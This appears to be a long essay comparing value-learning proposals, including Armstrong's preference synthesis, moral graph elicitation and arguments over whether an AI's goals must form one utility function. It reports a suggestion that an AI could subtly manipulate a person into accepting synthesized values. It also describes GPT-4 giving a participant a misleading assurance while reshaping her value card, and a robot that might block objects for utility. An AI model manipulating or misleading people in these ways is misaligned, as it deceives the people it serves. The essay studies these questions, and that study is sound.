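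In the robot example, the preference is that uncertain answers should count for less. Before combining the preferences, the learner subtracts each weight's standard deviation from it. The standard deviation measures how much the answer varied with the wording. The subtraction lowers the values from 9.84 to 9 and from 9.22 to 8.40.

The learner mixes the versions produced by the standard method and the new one, giving the new version the weight of the robot's preference about the method and the standard version a default weight, d. If the two weights are equal, a cube is worth about 9.42 and an egg about 8.81. If d is very large, the robot's opinion about the method makes almost no difference, and if d is close to zero, the new method replaces the standard one entirely. Armstrong points out that d is critical. It is not one of the robot's preferences, so asking the robot more questions would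 not reveal it.

In principle, he would let a person's preferences about the method determine the whole method, if someone found a way to do this that always reached an answer and did not let some preferences strengthen themselves. Until then, the standard method weights and adds up the person's preferences, including any preference against combining values this way.

### Preferences about oneself

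Armstrong wants to understand how black holes work, and he also wants some humans to understand them. If physicists understood black holes and he didn't, only the second preference would be satisfied. He calls the first an identity preference and thinks such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world. Adding identity preferences together would let a large gain in one compensate for the total loss of another, so he suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the lowest score.

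In the robot example, a second robot is sorting in the same room. Let U₃ be the first robot's score for its own sorting and U₃′ the other robot's score. Before the shift, the first robot says that it values both equally, which gives U₃ + U₃′. Halfway through, its answers show that it cares much more about its own score until it has caught up, and equally about both after that. The minimum of 2U₃ and U₃ + U₃′ fits this pattern. Since the answers do not change abruptly, Armstrong uses a smoothed version,

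−(1/λ) ln(e^(−λ·2U₃) + e^(−λ(U₃ + U₃′))),

where a larger λ makes the formula behave more like a strict minimum.

When λ = 0.1 and the first robot has 10 points and the other has 30, one more point for the first robot adds about 1.88 to the total, and one more for the other adds about 0.12. If the scores are reversed, a point for the first robot adds about 1.12 and a point for the other adds about 0.88.

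The learner still has to choose between the answer from before the shift and the answers from the middle of it. Without a relevant meta-preference, Armstrong's procedure needs a default. But if the robot has a strong meta-preference for using its later judgments, and wrongly expects them to match its earlier one, the learner would use the smoothed minimum, because the learner can predict the later judgments better than the robot can. Similarly, a person might sincerely say that she would be just as happy if a colleague led the project, and find out halfway through that she is not. U_H can correct someone's opinion of herself in cases like these, and whether the correction is welcome depends on how accurate the learner's prediction is.

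### Preferences that refer to themselves

Suppose someone thinks that all simple meta-preferences should count for less. That is itself a simple meta-preference, so it should count for less too, which weakens the reason to reduce its weight. "I want a simple moral system" is also simple, but it could strengthen itself each time the learner applied it.

Armstrong avoids both by ordering meta-preferences and letting each one affect only those below it. This excludes loops, but also any preference that really is about itself. He listed these among the agenda's open problems. The purely logical paradoxes seemed solvable to him with tools for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which deal with mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

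Armstrong was more worried about a practical problem. People tend to reject values because someone else is imposing them. If an AI gave Ruth a list of what she really preferred, she would probably reject it, even if she would have accepted every item had she thought of it herself. In effect, she prefers to reject whatever any synthesis procedure produces. Armstrong suggested involving her in the construction by showing her a first version and letting her help refine it. He also suggested that designers who were confident that U_H was safe might want the AI to manipulate her subtly towards accepting it.

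A reader asked why the AI should not let people object and change their U_H, since they would rebel even more if they discovered the manipulation. The reader was right. Armstrong argued that people's preferences are inconsistent and that they would insist on a slightly different version of whatever the machine proposed. But if many slightly different versions are acceptable, as Armstrong believes, the AI loses little by adopting the one Ruth insists on.

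### What the designer still decides

Even with all of these steps, the robot's preferences leave the designer to decide:

- whether one weight should stand for both the size of a preference and its importance;
- what to do with groups of situations that no comparison connects;
- how much a meta-preference changes the weights below it, and in what order meta-preferences act;
- the default weight d of the standard method;
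- whether to extend partial preferences to all worlds before combining them, which one commenter on the agenda doubted was necessary;
- which kinds of preference to treat separately.

Armstrong separates identity preferences from preferences about the world because he thinks errors about identity would be especially harmful. He does not separate selfish preferences from altruistic ones, or moral preferences from the rest, unless the person does.

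Extending a concept to new cases also takes a decision. If purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive on the belt, the robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a red cube and score it in proportion, or put purple objects in bins between the other two. Armstrong says the choice could come from the learning algorithm, a designer's default or the robot's meta-preferences. A purple object with twenty flat faces is harder to classify. This robot associates red cubes with sharp edges, so it counts the object as closer to a cube, but a robot with different associations might count it as an egg.

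Suppose that stranger things then appear on the belt, some alive and some glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If its utility function covers only the bins, it gains nothing by pressing the button. If the function still includes the belt, the robot may lose utility whenever an object that might count as a cube or an egg leaves the room. For an object that counts as half of each, the loss would be half of 4.44 plus half of 2, or 3.22. Given Armstrong's caution about ambiguous situations, pressing the button could then be worth up to 3.22 for each such object. The meta-preference that only the bins matter removes this reason to press the button. That meta-preference was about tidy sorting, and the robot may never have considered what it implied for living things on the belt.

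Armstrong hopes that most of these choices matter little and that any reasonable version will avoid disaster, partly because of separate safeguards. In the robot example, the choice between weighted and plain squares makes little difference. The default for unconnected groups matters more, because it halves a penalty and gives the opposite of the common-sense answer about the belt. People have far more preferences than the robot, which should connect more of the groups, but they also face more situations that none of their preferences was about.

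### From the sorting robot to image classifiers

Armstrong revised the agenda quickly. By September 2019 he had abandoned two definitions of a partial preference, as *Toy model piece #4* records. The first compared two fixed sets of worlds, so it could not express the view that more people are always better. The second allowed any consistent ranking of worlds, which he found admitted too many kinds of structure. A month later, the robot example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine preferences than the agenda's.

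In April 2021 he proposed a simpler system in *A possible preference algorithm*, and blamed the messiness of the earlier one on the many features of human preferences. The new system postponed most problems with vague concepts until researchers had a general solution to what he calls model splintering, the breakdown of the concepts that a goal relies on. It also left some decisions to the person's future selves, with the present self as intermediary, which brings it closer to the long reflection that he had tried to do without in the 2019 version.

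Gorman and Armstrong (2022) restated the case against taking people's words or choices at face value. By his AXRP interview later that year, Armstrong was working mainly on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly after model splintering. He described a benchmark of face photographs. In the training images, "happy" is written across smiling people and "sad" across unsmiling people, so a classifier could be using either the expression or the word. It then receives images in which the two disagree, and must notice this and produce several candidates for what the original labels meant.

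Armstrong also considered an even simpler task, in which each image shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either zero could also be used to sort the images. Which of these hundreds of features are worth separating depends on which ones no longer occur together in later, unlabelled images. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. Facts about the world therefore narrow down the possible extensions of a concept, but they do not determine which of the remaining ones to choose. Armstrong said that expecting exactly two candidate extensions for the faces was a human judgment about which features matter.

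For the remaining candidates, he suggested a cautious mixture, such as adding their logarithms. Suppose two extensions of someone's values score one future at 100 and 1, and another at 40 and 40. Simple addition favours the first future, 101 to 80. Adding natural logarithms favours the second, 7.4 to 4.6, because a high score on one extension no longer makes up so easily for a low score on the other.

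The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that some extensions have nothing in common. For example, a wish for a high bank balance could be extended to wanting the balance always high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Once the blockchain gets there, no mixture satisfies both. Armstrong accepted that mixing fails for directly opposed values, and called the cautious mixture a placeholder for a fuller method. He would ignore the second extension unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences hinted at the reversal. This rule is reasonable, but it is another normative assumption.

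He told Filan that, because he denies there are true values to reach, no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or shows that it must fail. He thought experiments would have to decide. He also did not know whether to extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or to start with the meta-preferences and extend the ordinary ones to match. The 2019 procedure had assumed an answer to that question.

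Armstrong's company had tested only a small part of the original plan. In the sorting example, he wrote the robot's preferences and weights himself and assumed that machine learning would recognize the unimportant differences between answers. He said this part would benefit most from a real learning system. Nobody in this work read partial preferences out of a person's mental models, measured their weights or computed anyone's U_H. The face benchmark tests whether a system can find several ways to extend one label. It contains no conflicting preferences of different strengths and no meta-preferences, so it gives no evidence about the formula that produced 10.46 and 8.60.

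## Asking people which values are wiser

Nobody has run Armstrong's procedure on a real person, but 500 Americans have gone through a different procedure for constructing values, called moral graph elicitation. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, developed it with funding from OpenAI, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes it. A language model interviews each participant about a difficult situation and writes what matters to them on a "values card". Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one card to another became wiser, and the moral graph records which moves they agreed made the person wiser. The graph is meant to guide one AI system that serves many people, so, unlike U_H, it doesn't represent a single person's values.

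### What goes on a card

The method follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it expresses something the person cherishes. A card lists several such criteria that people tend to use together. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person attends to the limits of the evidence and another to how a listener might misread the words.

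Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The interviewer, OpenAI's GPT-4, then asked about similar choices in the participant's own life, the good that a rule was meant to protect, or people they admired. It drafted a card expressing the participant's value, which the participant could correct, and 97% of participants got a card. If an existing card seemed to express the same value, the participant received that one instead, and 95% felt that it represented them well.

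If Ruth, the reluctant smoker, took part, her craving would probably never appear on a card. If she were asked what she cares about when she goes out to smoke, she might describe the moments when her colleagues talk freely, and the card would be about those. Armstrong's procedure would keep the craving and give it a weight.

### Three cards about homework

Three values participants raised about the homework question were inspiring discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. The discipline card includes role models and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The curiosity card lists moments when a person's eyes light up with interest.

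GPT-4 wrote a story linking the first two. Its narrator sticks to strict routines and feels exhausted, then gets absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend and concludes that curiosity leads to achievement more sustainably. Voters read the story with both cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance that with something else.

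Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom when motivation was the issue, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity. They thought neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment was the better value. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the person would have decided that a different good mattered.

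The method finds the leading card in each context with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. PageRank models a reader who starts at a random card. At each step, the reader follows an arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random card. If no arrow leads away from a card, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. The table gives the scores if all three cards are in one context, first with the arrow that participants agreed on and then with an invented second arrow from curiosity to family environment. The 85% is the customary setting for PageRank, used here for illustration.

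| Card | Discipline → curiosity only | With curiosity → family environment added |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiring discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

In the second case, curiosity and family environment each have one arrow pointing to them, so they would be tied in a simple count. PageRank puts family environment first because its arrow comes from a card that also has an arrow pointing to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

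The first case is less comfortable because curiosity beats family environment by almost two to one, although participants thought neither was better. Its lead comes entirely from having a less wise neighbour, the discipline card. If nobody had proposed that card, curiosity and family environment would have tied.

### What the trial found

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, adds that Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats, while Democrats gained more respect for others.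 It also describes cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started with different values and both judged a third value to be wiser.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two trials of the method behind Collective Constitutional AI, with 300 people in each. Participants post short statements on the website Pol.is and vote on one another's, and the most widely supported statements become principles for training a model. One trial covered general rules for a chatbot and the other covered the abortion question. The moral graph scored higher on every survey question they compared. It also gave more specific guidance than statements like "The AI should be fun", which a similar earlier exercise had produced. But the moral graph's participants had just spent 15 minutes with an interviewer that asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers, so some of their satisfaction may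 have come from the conversation itself.

Participants saw six cards, some written for their own question and some for the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply. They chose cards from the other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the software had picked the six partly for their similarity to the participant's own card, so the cards from other questions were already likely to appeal.

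The other result concerns the 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The designers hoped for this because they want experience to count without having to choose the experts. But only 22% of those interviews, about 13, produced that value card, so this is one encouraging example.

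### What the interviewer may have added

In one published transcript, a woman wrote that an abortion would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus wanted. GPT-4 asked about her life, and she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. GPT-4 then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. She refused again, and when it asked once more she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interview ended with the card unchanged.

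GPT-4's assurance was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to tune a single model for everyone. The card also expressed a religious tolerance that she had rejected twice. The leading value in that part of the graph, "faith-anchored personal growth", is even further from her first message because it stresses personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as reducing ideology. She might say that it replaced her belief with a more agreeable one. The institute concedes that some rules have no deeper value, and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else the person cares about.

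GPT-4 could also influence the result through the stories, because it wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. It could have written a story in the opposite direction, about someone who drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until a strict teacher shows him the satisfaction of finishing something. If voters liked that story equally well, their answers would reflect GPT-4's writing more than their views on discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they have not measured how much. Each participant judged three stories, for a total of at most 1,500 judgements, or about 15 for each arrow.

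Even so, the trial did ask people, whereas many alignment papers use language models in place of human judges. Smart and colleagues saw this so often when reviewing the literature that they added a question about whether anyone had consulted humans.

### The designers' choices, and Armstrong's

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the interview as uncovering values that people already have. They do not claim that the graph matches a final moral truth, and they say their definition of wisdom works without one. The graph depends on at least three choices that its participants did not make: only non-instrumental criteria count as values, a value judged wiser than another gains authority over it, and a rule turns votes into arrows and arrows into a ranking.

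Armstrong's weights involve a corresponding choice at each point:

| Decision | Armstrong's weights | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgements count | One person's | Those of everyone who voted on the stories |
| What goes in | Any preference in the person's mental models, including cravings | Criteria the person regards as part of living well |
| What makes a value count for more | How strongly the person feels it, adjusted by her meta-preferences | Votes that it is wiser than other values |
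| What happens in a conflict | A compromise between the weights | A third value that voters find wiser, or no recommendation |
| What happens without a comparison | Unconnected groups get equal average utility | PageRank still gives each card a score |
| What comes out | A number for every possible world | A leading card for each context |

Armstrong's approach and the graph differ most in how they treat strength of feeling. Armstrong's weights depend on it, while the graph gives equal votes to a parent who has built a family's life around discipline and a student with a passing opinion. Equal votes prevent people from gaining influence just by expressing their views more forcefully, but they also ignore how much each person stands to lose.

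The rule for admitting arrows is cautious. According to the institute, voters must agree on an arrow's direction, and their votes must not be too scattered among "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure". Disagreement over direction eliminated only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes to consider. Someone still has to decide how large a dissenting minority can be, and whether an arrow with 95% support should count for more than one with 60%. If no value balances a conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues would leave that conflict out of the graph. They suggest that a contest over power might need separate personalized models or an ordinary vote.

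### Agreement is not endorsement

The obvious objection is that a group's agreement that curiosity is wiser than discipline doesn't make curiosity the value of a parent who believes in discipline. The definition of "wiser" concerns a person who has learned to choose by the new value and no longer needs the old one. The voters judged a fictional narrator, and most had not made that change themselves.

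Klingefjord and colleagues reply that 89% of participants said their value had ended up in a fair position in the finished graph. Participants were asked this after seeing their own card beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The question doesn't support that much stronger claim, because someone can lose an election, think the count was fair and still prefer the losing candidate. The reply does answer a complaint about unfair treatment. It is also reasonable to say that a shared system needs only fair terms, but then the graph represents a settlement among people and should not be described as what each of them values.

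Klingefjord and colleagues report no later survey, so it is also unclear whether the agreement lasted. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney, repeating some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on average. In uncontroversial cases, they did so at most 1% of the time in the larger of the two studies, which had 82 recruits. Answers were less stable when the decision was harder. Choosing between patients is a different task from judging wisdom, but abortion is the kind of subject on which a single session is least reliable.

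Participants also had not used a model trained on their graph. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. Klingefjord raised $5,550 for the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model (*Wise AI*).

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* presents the moral graph as an example of a broader approach called thick models of value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman were among the paper's core contributors, so it extends their argument without independently confirming it. In anthropology, a thick description of an act includes its purpose and social meaning. A thick model likewise records why someone holds a value and how it relates to other values, which a ranking of options leaves out.

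Written principles have a different weakness because they can be too vague to settle what to do. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the instruction does not determine which of these is helpful. A thick model would specify how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity.

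The paper groups the possible constraints on what counts as a value or a norm into four kinds:

- **Topic or format:** a value must be part of living well, which excludes things that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
- **Practice:** a norm must be one that a community actually follows or accepts, or a value must come from grappling with real moral situations.
- **Fitness:** a value must prove useful from many points of view, as honesty does, or people must be able to justify a norm to one another.
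- **Improvement:** a value must correct an error in an earlier one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should come first.

The moral graph uses the first and the last. The paper compares such constraints to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what anyone says. This makes them sound more neutral than they are. The woman in the transcript wanted ChatGPT to follow a command from God, and the format turned it into a card about users' feelings of loyalty and the beliefs they already held. The format is defensible, but it affects the content of her value as well as its form.

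The paper calls thick models "still mostly theoretical". Its open questions include whether moral graphs can cover larger and more diverse populations, and whether the values people express this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways those people would endorse.

### Working out values during use

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) object to settling values before anyone uses the system. They think people often recognize what matters to them when a model gets it wrong, and that users should then be able to shape its response. They asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep a diary of responses that did not fit the situation. In four workshops, participants identified the values these responses put at risk and designed ways to intervene.

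Participants mostly described unexpected answers and failures in the task or the social exchange, and seldom abstract ethical violations. The values they named included research integrity and sustainability. They proposed sliders and maps for interpreting and adjusting a model's behaviour, and some wanted responsibility for it to be collective. The researchers recruited participants through personal academic networks, and the workshops did not test whether the proposed interfaces work. The study also does not explain how to combine the corrections of users who disagree. The moral graph is at least an attempt to do this.

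Some participants dealt with misalignment by no longer using the model for a task. That answer would be hard to record in the moral graph, because the graph's interview begins by asking how ChatGPT should respond.

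## Whether the output must be a single utility function

Klingefjord and colleagues are willing to leave a conflict between values out of the moral graph, whereas Armstrong's utility function, U_H, must score every possible world. Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from having this form, but he imposes it for practical reasons.

### Armstrong's reasons

The main argument for a single utility function is stability. If a helper that maximizes U considers rewriting its goals to maximize another function, V, it judges the change by U. A future in which it pursues V will usually score lower on U, so it keeps its current goal. A helper that cannot rank two options lacks this protection for those options. Its preferences give it no reason to avoid rewriting itself to favour one of them, and many such changes could leave it with goals nobody intended. Armstrong claims only that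 utility functions seem much more stable than other kinds of preference, and he offers no proof.

Another of his reasons for beginning with a stable result is that he expects human preferences to become stable soon anyway. If he is wrong and people's values keep changing for centuries, a function fixed now will go out of date.

His other reason is that a utility function can be used in new settings. A record of what Ruth does in the yard behind her office is little use to a helper that runs a hospital, but a function that scores outcomes applies in both places. Inverse reinforcement learning is also partly motivated by the hope of transferring goals between agents and situations.

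A reader who admired the agenda doubted that its output should be a utility function. Suppose a designer wants a robot that lets people correct it, and has a detector that scores how correctable a decision procedure is. A utility function scores worlds, so the designer needs one step that works out which decision procedure a world contains and another that turns the detector's score into utility. The robot then has to predict which world each decision procedure would lead to. Every step can introduce errors, even though the detector already measured what the designer wanted. The reader conceded that scoring worlds might be what keeps a goal stable as a system becomes more intelligent, and agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and that a utility function could be one product of it.

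### Ruth and the cancellation fee

Many writers on AI safety also argue that an agent without a utility function will accept trades that leave it worse off. Ruth's undecided attitude to mechanical lungs can test this argument. She could keep her own lungs (A), have the operation (B), or keep her own lungs and pay a £500 fee (A−). Let u1 score these options by how well they preserve her body as it is, and u2 by how healthy she will be, with money counting a little in both.

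| Option | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep her own lungs | 2 | 1 |
| A−: keep her own lungs and pay £500 | 1 | 0 |
| B: have the operation | 0 | 2 |

A beats A− on both functions. B comes last on u1 and first on u2, so Ruth can't rank it against either of the others. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. If she were indifferent between her own lungs and the operation, a £1 fee on either would make her prefer the other, but with a gap even a £500 fee doesn't give her a preference.

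A gap in someone's preferences is also different from a question they have never considered. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers it has never stored. So a learner that finds no ranking in Ruth has to determine whether she would form one if asked.

Now suppose the clinic takes bookings for free and charges £500 to cancel. Ruth books, because she considers the operation no worse than keeping her lungs. Then she cancels, because she considers paying £500 and keeping her lungs no worse than the operation. She has gone from A to B to A− and lost £500 for nothing, although she knew about the fee from the start. This is a money pump. It could not happen to someone with a single utility function, because if B scored at least as high as A, and A− at least as high as B, then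 A− would score at least as high as A.

### Whether exploitation forces a utility function

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite for the claim that any agent must maximize expected utility or risk such losses, and concluded that none proves it. The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One axiom, completeness, forbids gaps like Ruth's, but the theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose for no gain, but it assumes completeness.

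In the comments, Rohin Shah offered a small theorem that an agent's preferences cannot be cyclic if the agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it. He acknowledged that pricing every swap already assumes completeness. He agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd and thought others had already made the substantive criticism.

Thornley's policy for someone like Ruth is never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up keeping her lungs for free, she does not pay £500 to keep them. She either has the operation or never books it. The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she thinks ahead. To see why, suppose it ruled out A− and left her only an option C that she liked less than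 A−. Then C would also be worse than A, so booking could only have led to options worse than A, and she would not have booked.

Gustafsson thinks that completeness is a requirement of rationality, and he has a cleverer pump. Adapted to Ruth, it has four steps:

1. Pay £100 and keep her lungs, or go on.
2. Pay £200 and keep her lungs, or go on.
3. Have the operation for free, or go on.
4. Keep her lungs for free, or have the operation and pay £100.

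Ruth reasons backwards. At step 4 she prefers neither option, so she might end up paying for the operation. At step 3 she therefore takes the free operation, because going on could leave her paying for it and could not get her anything she prefers. So at step 2 she is choosing between paying £200 and having the operation, and she might do either. At step 1 she therefore pays £100, because going on might cost her £200 and could not get her anything she prefers to paying £100. Yet she could have gone on three times and kept her lungs without paying.

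Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. Ruth turns down the free operation at step 3, so the policy stops her from paying for it at step 4, and she can safely go on to the end. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to a plan unless they preferred to depart from it, but he denies that it does. The free operation is no longer available at step 4, and he thinks the fact that it once was should affect Ruth's choice no more than money she has already spent.

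That is a reasonable view of what rationality requires of Ruth, but it does little to show that a capable AI system will have complete preferences. Engineers can build the policy into a helper whether or not rationality requires it, and the helper loses nothing by its own preferences. But the policy needs a reliable record of what the helper has turned down, so a helper that loses its memory, or hands its work to a newer model, becomes exploitable again.

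Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets a higher standard, under which an agent should avoid sure losses and never pass up a sure gain. Suppose the clinic paid £100 to anyone who booked the operation and then cancelled. Someone who accepted only trades she strictly preferred would never book, and would miss the money. Petersen proposes a rule for sequences of choices that is meant to avoid both failures. A comment on Petersen's post objects that such an agent resolves the gap at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. A helper following the rule might pick the operation on its first day and then favour it as an ordinary maximizer would. The objection matters to researchers who deliberately want an AI system to have a gap, for example between being shut down and continuing to run, so that it will not spend resources to influence which one happens.

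Other philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Richard Bradley, 2015) develops a rule for rational choice without it. *Pick the sugar* (Seamus Bradley) uses a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that someone with incomparable options can still choose rationally over time. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called the completeness assumption very dubious.

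### What a merger adds

To turn Ruth's two functions into one, a learner has to give u1 some weight w, between 0 and 1, and u2 the rest. The merged scores are

- A: 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w
- A−: w
- B: 2(1 − w) = 2 − 2w

A ranks above B only if w is more than 1/3, and A− ranks above B only if w is more than 2/3.

| Weight on u1 | Merged ranking | What a helper does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | B, A, A− | Books the operation |
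| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A, B, A− | Leaves her lungs alone, but lets an existing booking stand |
| Above 2/3 | A, A−, B | Leaves her lungs alone, and pays £500 to cancel an existing booking |

Every row is safe from the clinic's pump, but each depends on an exchange rate between bodily integrity and health that Ruth never had. At w = 1/2, A is half a unit above B. The £500 fee is worth one unit, so if smaller fees count in proportion, the helper would pay up to £250 of Ruth's money to avoid the operation. At w = 0.6, it would pay up to £400. If Ruth really has a gap in her preferences, asking her cannot show which figure is right.

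Armstrong's procedure would supply a figure by default. It gives unconnected groups of options equal average utility. No comparison connects the operation to the other two options, so this rule places B halfway between A and A−, which amounts to w = 1/2. If the learner also considered keeping her lungs for a £1,000 fee, the average would fall and the same rule would raise the price from £250 to £500, even though Ruth's attitude to the operation would be the same.

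Where Ruth's own mental models include a tradeoff between health and money, as Armstrong hopes, merging her preferences into one utility function reflects something about her. The difficulty arises only where her models include no such tradeoff, but a system that scores every possible world will encounter many of these gaps.

### Keeping several functions

A learner could keep both of Ruth's functions and act only when they agree. It would refuse the £500 fee if she could keep her lungs for free. It would also be stable, because u1 and u2 would each give a lower score to a future in which it had no influence, so the learner would reject any rewriting that dropped either. The drawback is that the learner does nothing wherever the functions disagree, so Ruth stays as she is, which is a much better outcome under u1 than under u2.

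The philosopher Caspar Hare proposed a more permissive rule. In Kaivanto's simplified version, an option is permissible if it ranks first under at least one consistent way of filling the gaps. Ruth may keep her lungs or have the operation, but she may not pay the fee while she can still keep her lungs for free. Once she has booked, though, paying the fee ranks first under u1 among the remaining options, so the rule permits the losing sequence.

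Kaivanto fixes this by taking a vote among the strict rankings consistent with preferring A to A−. There are three: A, B, A−; B, A, A−; and A, A−, B. A comes first in two of them, so Ruth keeps her lungs. But if the worse option on the list had been the operation with a surcharge, B−, the consistent rankings would be B, A, B−; A, B, B−; and B, B−, A, and the operation would win by the same margin. The vote favours whichever option has an inferior version on the list. Kaivanto defends the vote as a way to infer preferences that are real but still unknown, but Armstrong and Steiner deny that there are such preferences to infer.

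Several functions can still give firm advice about some gambles. Suppose Ruth must choose between two sealed envelopes, one committing her to the operation and the other to keeping her lungs. If a coin toss decided which is which, and one envelope also contains £10, both functions give that envelope a higher average score. She should therefore take it, although she cannot rank the operation against keeping her lungs. The same advice follows from stochastic dominance, which is roughly the principle that one should prefer a gamble if it gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this principle for people who cannot rank every pair of outcomes.

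### Uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. Several principles look hard to reject, such as that making everyone happier is an improvement, but together they rank some populations in a circle. Setting an exchange rate between objectives does not help much, because a rate that sensibly balances total and average wellbeing for today's population might make the average irrelevant if technology allowed a far larger population. Learning from people doesn't remove the circle either, because the supervisors' own judgments contain it.

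One alternative to a single utility function is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. Eckersley proves that when the rankings required by several principles form a circle, a partial order must leave at least two of those principles open, because if all but one held, they would together imply that the last was false. The other alternative is to assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle in the circle, so in a circle of four, at least one principle has a 25% chance or more of being broken.

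A system that uses a partial order still needs a rule for cases where it finds no ranking. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal. Probabilities give more guidance. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 40% chance that u1 is right about Ruth and a 60% chance that u2 is. Averaging the scores favours her own lungs, by 1.4 to 1.2, but the operation has a 60% chance of being better. Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking. The operation leads by 20 points, so if the required margin is 30, the helper asks Ruth. This rule needs probabilities and a margin, but no common scale for u1 and u2. However, if Ruth has no true ranking, it is unclear what the 60% is a probability of, and the designer may have reintroduced the weight w and called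 it a probability.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Ruth's case suggests a reason for doubt, because both of her functions assign higher utility to having more money. If every function in a set is easier to satisfy with more resources, uncertainty about which is right gives a system no reason to stop acquiring resources.

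### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences, however the systems represent them. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Elsewhere, they think an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in that role have negotiated. Their arguments are brief and cover many topics, and they do not claim to settle any of their theses.

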